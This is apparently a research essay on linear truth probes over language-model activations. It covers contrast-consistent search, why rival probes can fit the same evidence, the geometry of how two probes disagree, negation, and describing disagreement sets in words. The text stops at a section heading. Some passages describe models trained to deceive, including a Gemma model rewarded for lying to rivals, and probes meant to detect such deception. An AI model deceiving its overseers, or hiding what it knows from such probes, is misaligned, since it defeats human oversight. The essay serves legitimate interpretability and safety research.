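# Describing in natural language the inputs on which two truth probes disagree

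## Truth probes, and why several can fit the same evidence

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to label a statement the model has just processed as true or false. Interest in such probes comes mostly from AI safety researchers, who worry that a model's output is a poor guide to the information inside it. A model trained to imitate human writing can repeat human mistakes, and one trained to please human raters can produce falsehoods that the raters fail to notice. A probe that could detect truth from the model's internal state would avoid both problems, and it might also work on questions that no person can answer.

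Two truth probes can agree on every statement people can check and still disagree on others, some of which nobody can label. One way to address this problem is to describe in plain language the inputs on which the probes disagree. A person who doesn't know whether a particular statement is true may still learn something from being told that the probes disagree on, for instance, texts about companies.

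### Activations, directions and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them. This list is the token's activation at that layer. Probing studies usually read the activation at the last token of a statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that each position draws only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last position has information from the whole input.

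An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is an arrow in that space. To measure how far an activation a lies along a direction θ, one multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products, which gives a single number, θ·a. A linear probe consists of a direction θ and an offset b. It adds the offset to θ·a and, in most versions, passes the result through the sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

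p(x) = σ(θ·a(x) + b)

Researchers treat p(x) as the probability that statement x is true, and classify x as true when p(x) is above 0.5. The probe divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to θ. Researchers compare two probes by the angle between their directions, usually as a cosine similarity (1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular), or by transfer (training a probe on one task and testing it on another).

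To train a probe, researchers usually collect statements that people can confidently label true or false, record the model's activation on each, and fit θ and b by logistic regression, which searches for the values that make those labels most probable.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a toy model of why a single direction might encode truth. A one-layer network reads a subject, its attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In some sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. If the network represents whether the first attribute was correct, it can predict the second with suitable confidence. A truth direction that has this effect appears during training, and it can appear even when every training sequence is true.

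High accuracy is weaker evidence for such a direction than it looks. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that any sufficiently rich set of features permits a linear readout, even a random set. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that without regularization (a penalty on large weights), a probe puts much of its weight on directions along which the activations barely vary. The correlations between those directions and the target are about the size of sampling error and do not recur in a fresh sample of prompts, and changing the activation along those directions does not move the model's output as it should. Two unregularized probes fitted to different samples of the same data could therefore presumably differ through noise alone. The paper claims that fitting without regularization should not lead to the directions the network uses, but it does not claim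 that regularization will.

### Training a probe without labels

Training a probe on labelled data requires known answers, but the questions of most interest are those for which people have none. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. For each yes-or-no question, the researcher writes two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". One must be true and the other false, but nobody has to know which. The model processes both texts, and the researcher subtracts from each activation the average over all texts with the same ending, so that the probe cannot simply detect the word "Yes".

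A linear probe then assigns probabilities p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), and training adjusts its weights to make the sum of two terms small:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe trained on this term alone could give 0.5 to everything, which is useless. The confidence term removes that solution because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. The confidence term alone also has a useless solution, giving 0 every time. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 to a pair has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5.

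Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. They note that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the first prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual, not because it was false.

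Neither term of the CCS loss determines which side of the boundary means "true", so a probe that is right on every question and one that is wrong on every question both have zero loss. For each test set, Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two readings gave the higher accuracy, so CCS could never score below 50% in their evaluation. A single yes-or-no choice resolves this ambiguity. The larger problem is that other properties besides truth also take opposite values on a statement and its negation, such as whether a typical person would call the statement true.

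### Few candidates, or exponentially many

Collin Burns, the first author, saw the larger gap and proposed a way to close it. He expected a future, more capable model to have at least two truth-like features, one for what a human would say and one for what the model itself had worked out. But he guessed that there would be few in total, because on an arbitrary question it is useful for a language model to compute whether the answer is true and whether people would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt mentions him.

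If there are few features, a researcher can list them by finding one probe with a low loss, then searching for another low-loss probe whose outputs are uncorrelated with those of the first, and continuing until no more turn up. Truth should be somewhere on the list, and picking it out would take only a few bits of information, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Burns imagined one to three bits, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would make little difference. He thought that producing the short list might be almost the whole problem. He also sketched tests for telling the last candidates apart, such as comparing their behaviour on questions where people have no opinion.

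A critic replied that the list could be exponentially long, and gave a construction. Suppose the activations have d dimensions and the model stores each fact along its own axis, so that fact 1 is the vector (1, 0, 0, …), fact 2 is (0, 1, 0, …), and the negation of a fact is the same vector with its sign flipped. Any direction whose entries are all +1 or −1 has a dot product of +1 or −1 with each fact, and the opposite dot product with the fact's negation. With enough scaling, each of these 2^d directions is a perfectly consistent and perfectly confident probe. With three facts there are eight such probes, and one of them, (1, −1, 1), classifies the facts as true, false and true with the same loss as the other seven.

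With a few thousand dimensions, there are too many candidates to enumerate. Perhaps a worse problem is that picking one direction among 2^d takes d bits, which in this construction means one answer for each fact, so searching without labels would not have reduced the labelling needed.

The critic did not think real networks store facts this way. In his more realistic version, the model stores facts in groups, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. Truth would then be one combination of groups, and every other combination would score equally well on the loss. In that case, he expected the exponent to be in the hundreds.

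One argument for the short list is that a network cannot compute more distinct things than its parameters can encode, and the number of parameters grows roughly as d² log d, far more slowly than 2^d. The critic answered that this limits how many features the model computes, whereas CCS returns any direction with a low loss, whether or not the model computes anything with it. He seems to be right, since nothing in the two terms of the loss depends on how the network uses the direction. He allowed that also requiring the direction to be a real feature of the network might shorten the list, but said he did not know what that requirement should be.

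He also suggested a way to handle a long list without enumerating it. For any given input, his method trains a predictor to be as consistent as possible while giving that input a different verdict from the one it gives plainly good cases. If training finds a consistent predictor, the method treats the input as suspect. This test should catch whatever the model's own truth feature would catch, but it would also raise false alarms whenever some other coherent viewpoint separates the input from the good cases.

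### The loss is compatible with any feature

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can have the best possible loss without tracking truth. Let h be any property that sorts questions into 0 and 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and let the probe be p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The consistency term is zero because the two values add up to one, and the confidence term is zero because one of them is always 0. The probe therefore has the best possible loss, and its verdict on each question is h(q). A second theorem, which uses a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, shows that for any probe and any pattern of verdicts, there is a probe with exactly the same loss that gives those verdicts.

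The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them, as the paper explicitly says. The construction with one axis per fact does show, though, that linear probes can express them all in at least one idealized case. The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the optimizer and the model, and experiments are needed to determine whether it tracks truth.

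Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on three language models, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They compared it with two simpler methods that don't use the consistency of truth. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into two clusters. In the first experiment, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and each review had either "Banana" or "Shed" appended at random. On Chinchilla, all three methods did no better than chance at classifying sentiment. PCA and k-means sorted the texts by the final word, and so did CCS in many of its runs, which differed only in their random initial weights.

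Next they replaced the odd words with a sentence saying that a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The paper notes that even here the probes may have tracked only whether the two sentiment words in the text matched, not Alice's opinion itself.

The most important experiment for rival probes used short texts about fourteen topics. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, when she always answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. The final text in each prompt came without her answer. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given, and the others predicted the right one. The probes did well on the other thirteen topics. They again differed only in their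 random starting weights.

This is an unusually clean case of rival probes, because they share the same data and loss and disagree on only one kind of input. It has limits, though. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic, and one of the smaller models, which was instruction-tuned, kept high accuracy under both prompts. The disagreement was also easy to describe because the experimenters had built it in.

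Farquhar and colleagues concluded that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. In line with this, CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than independent methods of equal accuracy would, which suggests that the consistency term has little effect on which feature CCS finds. They also rejected the idea that truth-like features are few, arguing that a model predicting internet text would benefit from features for superstitions and for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Resolving their disagreement with Burns requires knowing whether a model computes such viewpoints on every input or only where the context calls for them. The Alice prompts cannot show this, because they put the viewpoint into the context.

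### What later work has found

The problem also affects methods other than CCS. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One was easy-to-hard training, in which a probe learns from labelled easy statements (about which of two numbers is larger) in the hope that it will also work on hard ones. On school mathematics problems, adding a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, which fits the idea that a feature's prominence determines whether a method picks it up. On statements by politicians and other public figures, nearly every method produced labels that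 matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when prompted for correctness.

Canavan and colleagues also tried something close to Burns's enumeration. They took 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or successive principal components, hoping that at least one would track truth. They then summed the probes' scores, weighting each probe by its agreement with the rest of the ensemble or its accuracy on an easy labelled dataset. The ensembles of principal components were the only probing methods that avoided the political-leaning trap, but no variant was reliable across the tests. A weighted sum also merges the candidates into a single score, which doesn't show where they differ.

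Labels do not remove the difficulty if they all come from one kind of situation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it honestly to an ally and reversed to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so fitting a probe to either set of labels gives the same probe, and it is impossible to tell from those trials which of the two it measures.

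Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under one particular system prompt. One was fitted to ally trials under that prompt, and the other to ally trials under a different, default prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and values near 0 mean the ranking is reversed.

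Jayabahu's remedy is to add rival trials, labeled with their true bits, to the training data. For a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through reward to deceive rivals, this raised the score on rival trials from 0.006 to 1.000. The better-scoring probe also had about twice as much training data, so the gain may not come from the labels alone, and in this game the probe can read the bit from the prompt. The more important limit here is that the remedy needs labels on exactly the cases where the readings give different answers.

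It is less clear how often truth probes disagree in practice. *Discovering Latent Knowledge* reported good transfer between quite different tasks, but *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks pointed in nearly perpendicular directions and mostly failed to transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, reported that the truth direction for affirmative statements and a more general one grow more consistent as models become more capable. If that trend holds, probes fitted on different kinds of statement may converge in stronger models. Convergence would not show that the probes track truth, since they could all track the same prominent falsehood. Canavan and colleagues studied models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and Jayabahu studied models of 3 to 32 billion, so how probes behave in the largest current models is an open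 question.

### Two probes and no label

Suppose the search has gone as well as Burns hoped and has left two candidate probes, A and B, which both fit every item that people can check. The agreement set, the inputs to which they give the same verdict, can't help us choose between them, and both may be wrong there. On the disagreement set, where one gives "true" and the other "false", exactly one of them is right about each item that has a definite answer. A few trusted labels from that set would help a lot in choosing between them. But the set may consist largely of questions that people can't answer, which are the questions that made the probes attractive. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure in this setting can go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

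A description in words would let people use other knowledge to judge the probes. In the Alice experiment, a person who had read the prompt and learned that B disagrees with A only on texts about companies would suspect B without sorting any texts. Probes may not differ so simply when no experimenter has planted the difference.

Researchers have worked on parts of this problem separately. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Fabien Roger built several different probes in 2023 that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. Canavan and colleagues assembled hundreds of probes. Jayabahu came closest to the full problem by producing two probes that scored perfectly on the checkable cases but gave opposite rankings elsewhere. However, he knew the right answers throughout and did not need to describe the difference in words. Others have built tools that describe in plain language how two collections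 of text differ, or what a vector inside a network represents. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have described the inputs on which rival truth probes disagree, tested the description, and used it to choose between the probes.

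## The inputs on which two probes disagree

Running two truth probes, A and B, over a collection of texts divides it into an agreement set and a disagreement set. The disagreement set has two parts: the texts that A classifies as true and B as false, and the texts that A classifies as false and B as true.

The disagreements a researcher finds between two probes depend on the texts she collects as well as on the probes. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021) made this point in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* about classifiers that make predictions from a table of data, such as which customers will leave a company. They considered pools of classifiers with nearly equal performance on held-out items, and defined the discrepancy region as the part of the input space where at least two members of the pool give different predictions. The region includes points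 that no real item occupies. Similarly, two trained probes disagree in a fixed region of activation space, and a researcher finds only the parts of it that her texts reach. If she collects only affirmative statements, she may see almost no disagreement between two probes that disagree on half of all negated statements.

Two probes can disagree on a large share of inputs. On the datasets that Renard and colleagues tested, classifiers whose performance differed by less than 5% disagreed on between 10.64% and 28.81% of the held-out items. An item counts if even one classifier in the pool disagrees with the others, so any two would presumably disagree less often. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's. It scores the probes separately on the items where the two models' correctness labels differ, which made up about 20% of the data.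 A score over the whole dataset can hide a difference between probes that appears only on those items.

### The geometry of two linear probes

In the simplest case, probes A and B are linear with no offset, and their directions u and v both have length 1. Let h be the activation for some text. A classifies the text as true when u·h is positive, and B does so when v·h is positive. The probes therefore disagree when u·h and v·h have opposite signs, or equivalently when (u·h)(v·h) < 0.

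Now put s = u + v and d = u − v, where d is the difference direction. Adding and subtracting gives

u·h = (s·h + d·h)/2

v·h = (s·h − d·h)/2

and multiplying these gives

(u·h)(v·h) = [(s·h)² − (d·h)²]/4

The product is negative, and the probes therefore disagree, exactly when |d·h| > |s·h|. In that case, A labels the text "true" and B labels it "false" if d·h is positive, and the labels are reversed if d·h is negative.

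A large score along the difference direction d is therefore not enough for the probes to disagree. If d·h = 3 and s·h = 5, then u·h = 4 and v·h = 1, and both probes classify the text as true. If d·h = 3 and s·h = 1, then u·h = 2 and v·h = −1, and they disagree. The probes may thus agree on all the texts that score highest along d, which complicates describing d in words.

The smaller the angle φ between u and v, the harder it is for a text to fall in the disagreement set. The vectors s and d are perpendicular, because s·d = u·u − v·v = 0, and their lengths are 2cos(φ/2) and 2sin(φ/2). When the cosine similarity of u and v is 0.9, φ is about 26 degrees, s has length 1.95 and d has length 0.45. The probes then disagree only on activations that extend more than about 4.4 times as far in the direction of d as in the direction of s.

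To turn this into a rate, one needs an assumption about the activations. The easiest one is that they form an isotropic Gaussian cloud, which is centred on zero and spreads equally in every direction. Only the part of h that lies in the plane of u and v affects either verdict, and within that plane every angle is equally likely. Each probe's boundary is a line through the origin, and the two lines cross at the angle φ. The probes disagree in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which take up 2φ of the full 2π, so

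disagreement rate = φ/π

Two probes with a cosine of 0.99 disagree on about 4.5% of inputs. At a cosine of 0.9 they disagree on about 14%, which would be more than 140,000 of a million texts. Perpendicular probes disagree on half of all inputs.

### Why real activations depart from this

Real activations are far from isotropic. In the data behind *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the activations have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all of their variation lies in fewer than 100. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* examines layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the activations have 4,096 dimensions and each direction would account for 0.024% of the variance if they were isotropic. For simple statements about cities, the truth direction accounts for 17% of the variance and a single other direction accounts for 29%. For arithmetic statements, the truth direction accounts for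 1% or less and the largest other direction for 28% to 36%.

This changes the disagreement rate a great deal, even when the angle between the probes stays the same. Suppose the cosine is 0.9 and the activations' components along d and s are uncorrelated. If the activations vary four times as much along d as along s, the rate rises from 14% to 47%. If they vary a quarter as much along d as along s, it falls to 3.6%.

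One correction is to weight each direction by how much the activations vary along it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together, the weighted (or Mahalanobis) cosine is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

For Gaussian activations centred on zero, the two probes disagree on a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of inputs, where ρ is the correlation between their scores.

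The weighted cosine has been a good predictor of how well a probe trained in one domain ranks true statements above false ones in another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, it explained 98% of the variation in cross-domain AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. It explained at least 95% under every condition tested, while the plain cosine explained as little as 1% in one of them. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports the same pattern under eight conditions that vary the model, the layer and the concept domain. Most of the scores along probe directions were close to Gaussian, and the exceptions, which had unusually heavy tails, came mainly from a dataset of sycophantic lies. These experiments measured transfer rather than how often two probes disagree. The Gaussian formula implies that the weighted cosine also predicts disagreement, but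 it requires the activations to be centred on zero and roughly Gaussian.

Centring often fails, because the average activation differs from one kind of text to another. A researcher who subtracts the average of her training statements and then tests on something else will find the new cloud displaced from the point where the two boundaries cross. Offsets have a similar effect. If the probes have offsets b_A and b_B, the condition for disagreement becomes

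|d·h + b_A − b_B| > |s·h + b_A + b_B|

Two probes with the same direction have d = 0, but they still disagree on every text whose score falls between their thresholds. Counting disagreements on actual texts is therefore better than predicting them from the angle.

### Leaving out the near misses

Most of the inputs on which two similar probes disagree are borderline cases. In the isotropic case with a cosine of 0.9 between the probes, at least one probe's score is no more than a quarter of a standard deviation from its threshold in about 83% of disagreements. A description of these inputs would mostly describe borderline texts. It might mention vague wording or obscure subjects, but it would reveal little about what the two probes measure.

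To deal with this, the researcher can set a confidence margin m and count a text as disputed only if one probe's score is at least m above its threshold and the other's is at least m below. In the same isotropic case, a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation cuts the disagreement rate from 14% to 2.4%, and half a standard deviation cuts it to 0.16%. With the larger margin, 1,000 texts would yield one or two disputed texts, so a margin makes sense only with a large collection. A disagreement rate means little without the value of m, because the rate depends so heavily on it.

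The nearest evidence on real models comes from comparing a probe with the model's own answers. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, trained linear probes on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three datasets of questions and factual claims. They also queried each model directly, which means reading off the probability it gives to each possible answer. They then sorted the cases where probe and query differed into three classes:

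- Confabulation, in which the query is confidently wrong and the probe has low confidence.
- "Deception", in which the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier work and did not mean that the model intends to deceive.
- Heterogeneity, in which the probe does better on some inputs and the query does better on others.

Most mismatches occurred where the probe or the query was uncertain. On two of the datasets, confident contradictions were rare, and the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. The "deception" class contained many examples only on CREAK, a set of crowdsourced factual claims, and there the probe also made many errors. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt might have changed the CREAK results substantially. This is plausible, since GPT-J's direct answers were 50.4% accurate on CREAK,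 about the same as guessing, compared with 71.0% for the probe.

No one seems to have applied this scheme to two rival probes, but it carries over easily. Sorting disagreements into the three classes requires truth labels, but a researcher without them can still separate the texts on which both probes are confident from those on which only one is. A margin keeps only the first group, so it misses topics on which one probe is confident and the other consistently is not. Those differences are interesting too, so it seems best to describe the two groups separately.

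Two rival probes might each be right on part of the disagreement set, in which case the question of which one tracks truth has no good answer. A similar split appeared between GPT-J's probe and query on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the query, so each had information that the other lacked.

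Two probes' probabilities are not on a common scale, because a probe with larger weights gives more extreme probabilities. It is therefore fairer to set the margin in units of each probe's own standard deviation. Texts that fail the margin should go into neither the disagreement set nor the agreement set. Putting them in the agreement set would mean comparing clear disagreements with a mixture of agreements and weaker disagreements.

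### Negation, the best-studied case

Researchers already know one property on which truth probes split, which is whether a statement contains a negation. Probes that had learned only from affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", turned out to fail on statements with "not" in them. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a simple model of the activations. They took affirmative statements on six topics, made a negated version of each by inserting "not", and approximated each activation as

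a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G, the general truth direction, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The vector t_P, the polarity-sensitive truth direction, points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

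On affirmative statements, p = 1 and the truth-related part of the activation is τ(t_G + t_P). A probe that learns from these statements alone can use t_A = t_G + t_P, which separates them well. On negated statements the truth-related part is τ(t_G − t_P), and its score along t_A is

τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still works on negated statements. If they have the same length, its score on negated statements carries no information about truth, and if t_P is longer, the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones.

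Bürger and colleagues worked mainly with layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98, while t_A did not separate true from false negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* covers every layer of a closely related model and finds that t_G and t_P each explain about a third of the truth-related variance at layer 12. At layer 7, t_P explains about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities have an AUROC close to 0 on the negated versions, which means they rank almost every true-false pair in the wrong order. By layer 16, t_G explains more than t_P, and these probes work on negated statements too. So whether two probes disagree about negation can depend on the layer from which a researcher reads the activations.

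*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, puts each fact in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gives t_A for the affirmative forms and t_N for the negated forms. The general direction is proportional to t_A + t_N, and the polarity-sensitive direction to t_A − t_N. If A uses t_A, B uses t_N, and the two vectors have the same length, then s points along the general direction and d along the polarity-sensitive one. The difference between the probes then has a clear meaning, "truth for affirmative statements and falsehood for negated ones", though this is awkward to put in a short phrase.

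Stronger models may make this disagreement less common. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same six topics. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for its instruction-tuned version. A probe can do better than chance and still disagree with a more general probe on many negated statements. Bürger's estimate of t_G also works in a larger model. In *Social Priors* (2026), the general direction for Qwen3-32B had an AUC of 1.0 within affirmative and within negated statements, but this does not show that a probe trained only on affirmative statements would do as well.

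Negation is unlikely to be the only such property. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed a premise before each statement they probed. Replacing the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters often changed the probes' outputs, although it should not change whether the statement is true. They trained some probes on statements alone and others on statements with their premises. Probes from the two groups might well disagree on statements that follow irrelevant text.

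### What to compare the disagreement set with

A description of a set of texts is useful only in comparison with another set, because features common to all texts don't distinguish the set being described. The choice of comparison set can completely change the description.

Suppose a researcher runs two probes over 1,000 statements, of which half contain a negation and half of each kind are true. To keep the margin out of the arithmetic, suppose that every score is well clear of both thresholds. The probes disagree on 250 statements, 10 affirmative and 240 negated, which fall evenly into the two signed halves:

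| | Agreement set | A true, B false | A false, B true | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 490 | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Negated | 260 | 120 | 120 | 500 |
| Total | 750 | 125 | 125 | 1,000 |
| Share negated | 35% | 96% | 96% | 50% |

The description "contains a negation" fits 96% of the disputed statements and 35% of the agreement set. The contrast with the whole collection is weaker, 96% to 50%, because the whole collection includes the disputed statements. Negated statements make up 96% of each signed half of the disputed statements, so a method that looks for differences between the halves would never produce this description.

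The only remaining difference between the halves may be whether their statements are true. Suppose B is a general truth probe that is right about all these statements, and A gets some negated statements backwards. Then the statements that A classifies as true and B as false are all false, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". The statements in the other half are all true, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Both halves have the same topics and grammar. An accurate description of how the first half differs from the second would be "the statements are false", but people cannot make that judgment for the questions that matter most. If A is right instead, the same description applies to the other half.

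The signed halves can still be useful. Suppose A disagrees with B on a different 250 statements, again 10 affirmative and 240 negated, because A is now biased toward affirmative statements. It classifies nearly all negated statements as false, including 240 of the 250 true ones, and classifies 10 false affirmative statements as true. All 240 disputed negated statements then fall in the half where A gives "false" and B gives "true", and the 10 affirmative ones fall in the other half. The first half is therefore 100% negated and the second 0%. Comparing all 250 disagreements with the agreement set gives 96% and 35% negated, as before.

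Comparing the disagreement set with the agreement set shows which kinds of input the probes disagree on, while comparing the signed halves shows whether some feature of the text pushes one probe's verdict in a consistent direction. The model of Bürger and colleagues includes the reversing kind of feature as t_P. They also fitted a separate direction that points from negated to affirmative statements, which their classifier uses because the two kinds of statement need slightly different thresholds. A probe whose direction leans towards that one would consistently favour affirmative statements. If negation stands out in the first comparison but not in the second, that is evidence that one probe reverses its verdicts on negated statements.

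Other comparison sets hold one thing fixed, such as A's verdict. Someone who already relies on A might ask which statements B rejects among those that A classifies as true. In the running example, assuming that the agreed statements are split evenly between true and false verdicts, A classifies 500 statements as true. B rejects 125 of them, of which 96% are negated, and accepts 375, of which 35% are negated. This comparison keeps the direction of the disagreement while still showing the difference in negation, and it seems to be a good default.

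It is also useful to compare the 240 disputed negated statements with the 260 on which the probes agree, because negation can't explain why A and B disagree on only one group. Topic is the most likely explanation. The affirmative-trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B worked on the negated statements of four topics out of six, and Bürger and colleagues found that statements about cities remained separable after they removed both t_G and t_P from the training activations, which suggests that the model has features that correlate with truth only within a topic. If so, "contains a negation and is about translation" might be a better description than "contains a negation".

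The disagreement set also depends on the make-up of the collection. In the example, the probes disagree on 2% of affirmative statements and 48% of negated ones. If only 50 of the 1,000 statements contained a negation, the same rates would give 19 disputed affirmative statements and 24 disputed negated ones. The share of negated statements in the disagreement set would fall from 96% to 56%, even though the probes were unchanged. Since the point is to learn how the probes differ on the questions people can't answer, the collection should contain such questions, in roughly the proportions in which they will come up.

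### Explaining disagreements between classifiers of tables

Renard and colleagues came closest to describing a region of disagreement, though for tabular data rather than text. Their algorithm, Discrepancy Interval Generation (DIG), needs only the classifiers' predictions. It connects each training item to nearby items when the classifiers give the two different labels, or when they already disagree about one of them. It then splits each connection at its midpoint, gets every classifier's prediction there, and repeats this to narrow down the stretch on which the classifiers disagree. For a new item, DIG returns the nearest such stretches as an explanation. In their illustration, a bank's classifier rejects a loan application from a person aged 38, and DIG shows that equally good classifiers disagree for ages between 38 and 40.

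They tested whether the points DIG generated could be used to predict which new items the classifiers would disagree on. The F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and is 1 at best, ranged from 0.45 on the customer data to 0.97 on an artificial dataset. DIG beat the alternatives they tried on every dataset but the customer data. On average, between 83% and 97% of the length of the stretches lay inside the true region of disagreement, compared with 25% to 63% without the repeated splitting. On a dataset of house prices, grouping the points of disagreement revealed a cluster of districts with high crime rates. The training data covered these districts poorly, which suggests where to collect more data.

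Little of this helps with truth probes directly. For two linear probes, |d·h| > |s·h| defines the region of disagreement exactly, so there is no need to search for it. The midpoint between two activations may also not be the activation of any text. The main obstacle is that the journal version, *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Classification* (2024), like the earlier one, deals with tabular data. Every column there already has a name, such as "age" or "number of rooms", so a range from 38 to 40 in the age column is already an explanation. The coordinates of an activation have no such names, so any description has to come from the texts themselves or from some way of translating directions into language.

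## Descriptions as testable statements about a set of texts

A description of the disagreement set is easier to check if it is a predicate, a condition that a single text either meets or does not meet, such as "contains a negation". An impression formed by reading a few dozen disputed statements, such as "these are the tricky ones", is harder to check. Two people who have never seen the rest of the collection can apply the predicate to "The city of Paris is not in Australia" and should get the same answer. Applying it to every text gives the percentage of texts that meet it in the disagreement set and in the agreement set, and the gap between the two percentages shows how well the description separates the sets.

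Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built a system that automatically looks for such descriptions for any two collections of text. One language model, the proposer, takes a few texts from each collection and generates candidate descriptions, and another, the verifier, checks each candidate on many more texts. Later systems mostly keep this split because checking a description, even on thousands of texts, is much easier than coming up with one.

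### Comparisons and statements about a group

When asked how two collections of texts differ, language models tend to answer with a comparison. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, compared highly rated Urban Dictionary definitions with other definitions. One description their system suggested for the highly rated ones was "more likely to include slang or colloquial terms". That may be true of the collection, but a single definition either includes slang or doesn't. Their software therefore looks for comparative adjectives and adverbs, and a language model rewrites any description that has one, in this case as "includes slang or colloquial terms".

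Rewriting a comparison as a statement about a single text can change the claim. Suppose "sounds happier than those from Group B" becomes "sounds happy". If nearly every text in both collections sounds happy, the new description fits both equally well, even though the original claim may have been correct. A threshold can sometimes preserve the difference. For example, "is longer" can't be judged for one text alone, but it can be replaced with "has more than 20 words".

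Group statements that contain no comparative are harder to catch. When the system compared reviews of American Airlines and Delta, it proposed "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Read literally, this can be true only of American Airlines reviews, even if Delta's passengers complain about the staff just as often. The testable version is "mentions staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". With two truth probes, the equivalent mistake would be a description such as "is a negated statement that confuses probe A". It fits the disagreement set better than the agreement set by definition, and nobody could check it by reading the statement.

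A predicate must also mean the same thing to everyone who applies it. Zhong and colleagues point out that "mentions people" seems clear but is hard to apply to "I woke up this morning". It is similarly hard to decide whether "contains a negation" is true of "Paris lies outside Australia" or "It is false that Paris is in Australia". It is best to settle such cases before counting, for instance by using "contains the word 'not'" as the description, because a researcher who settles them afterwards may favour the description she likes.

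### How the 2022 system works

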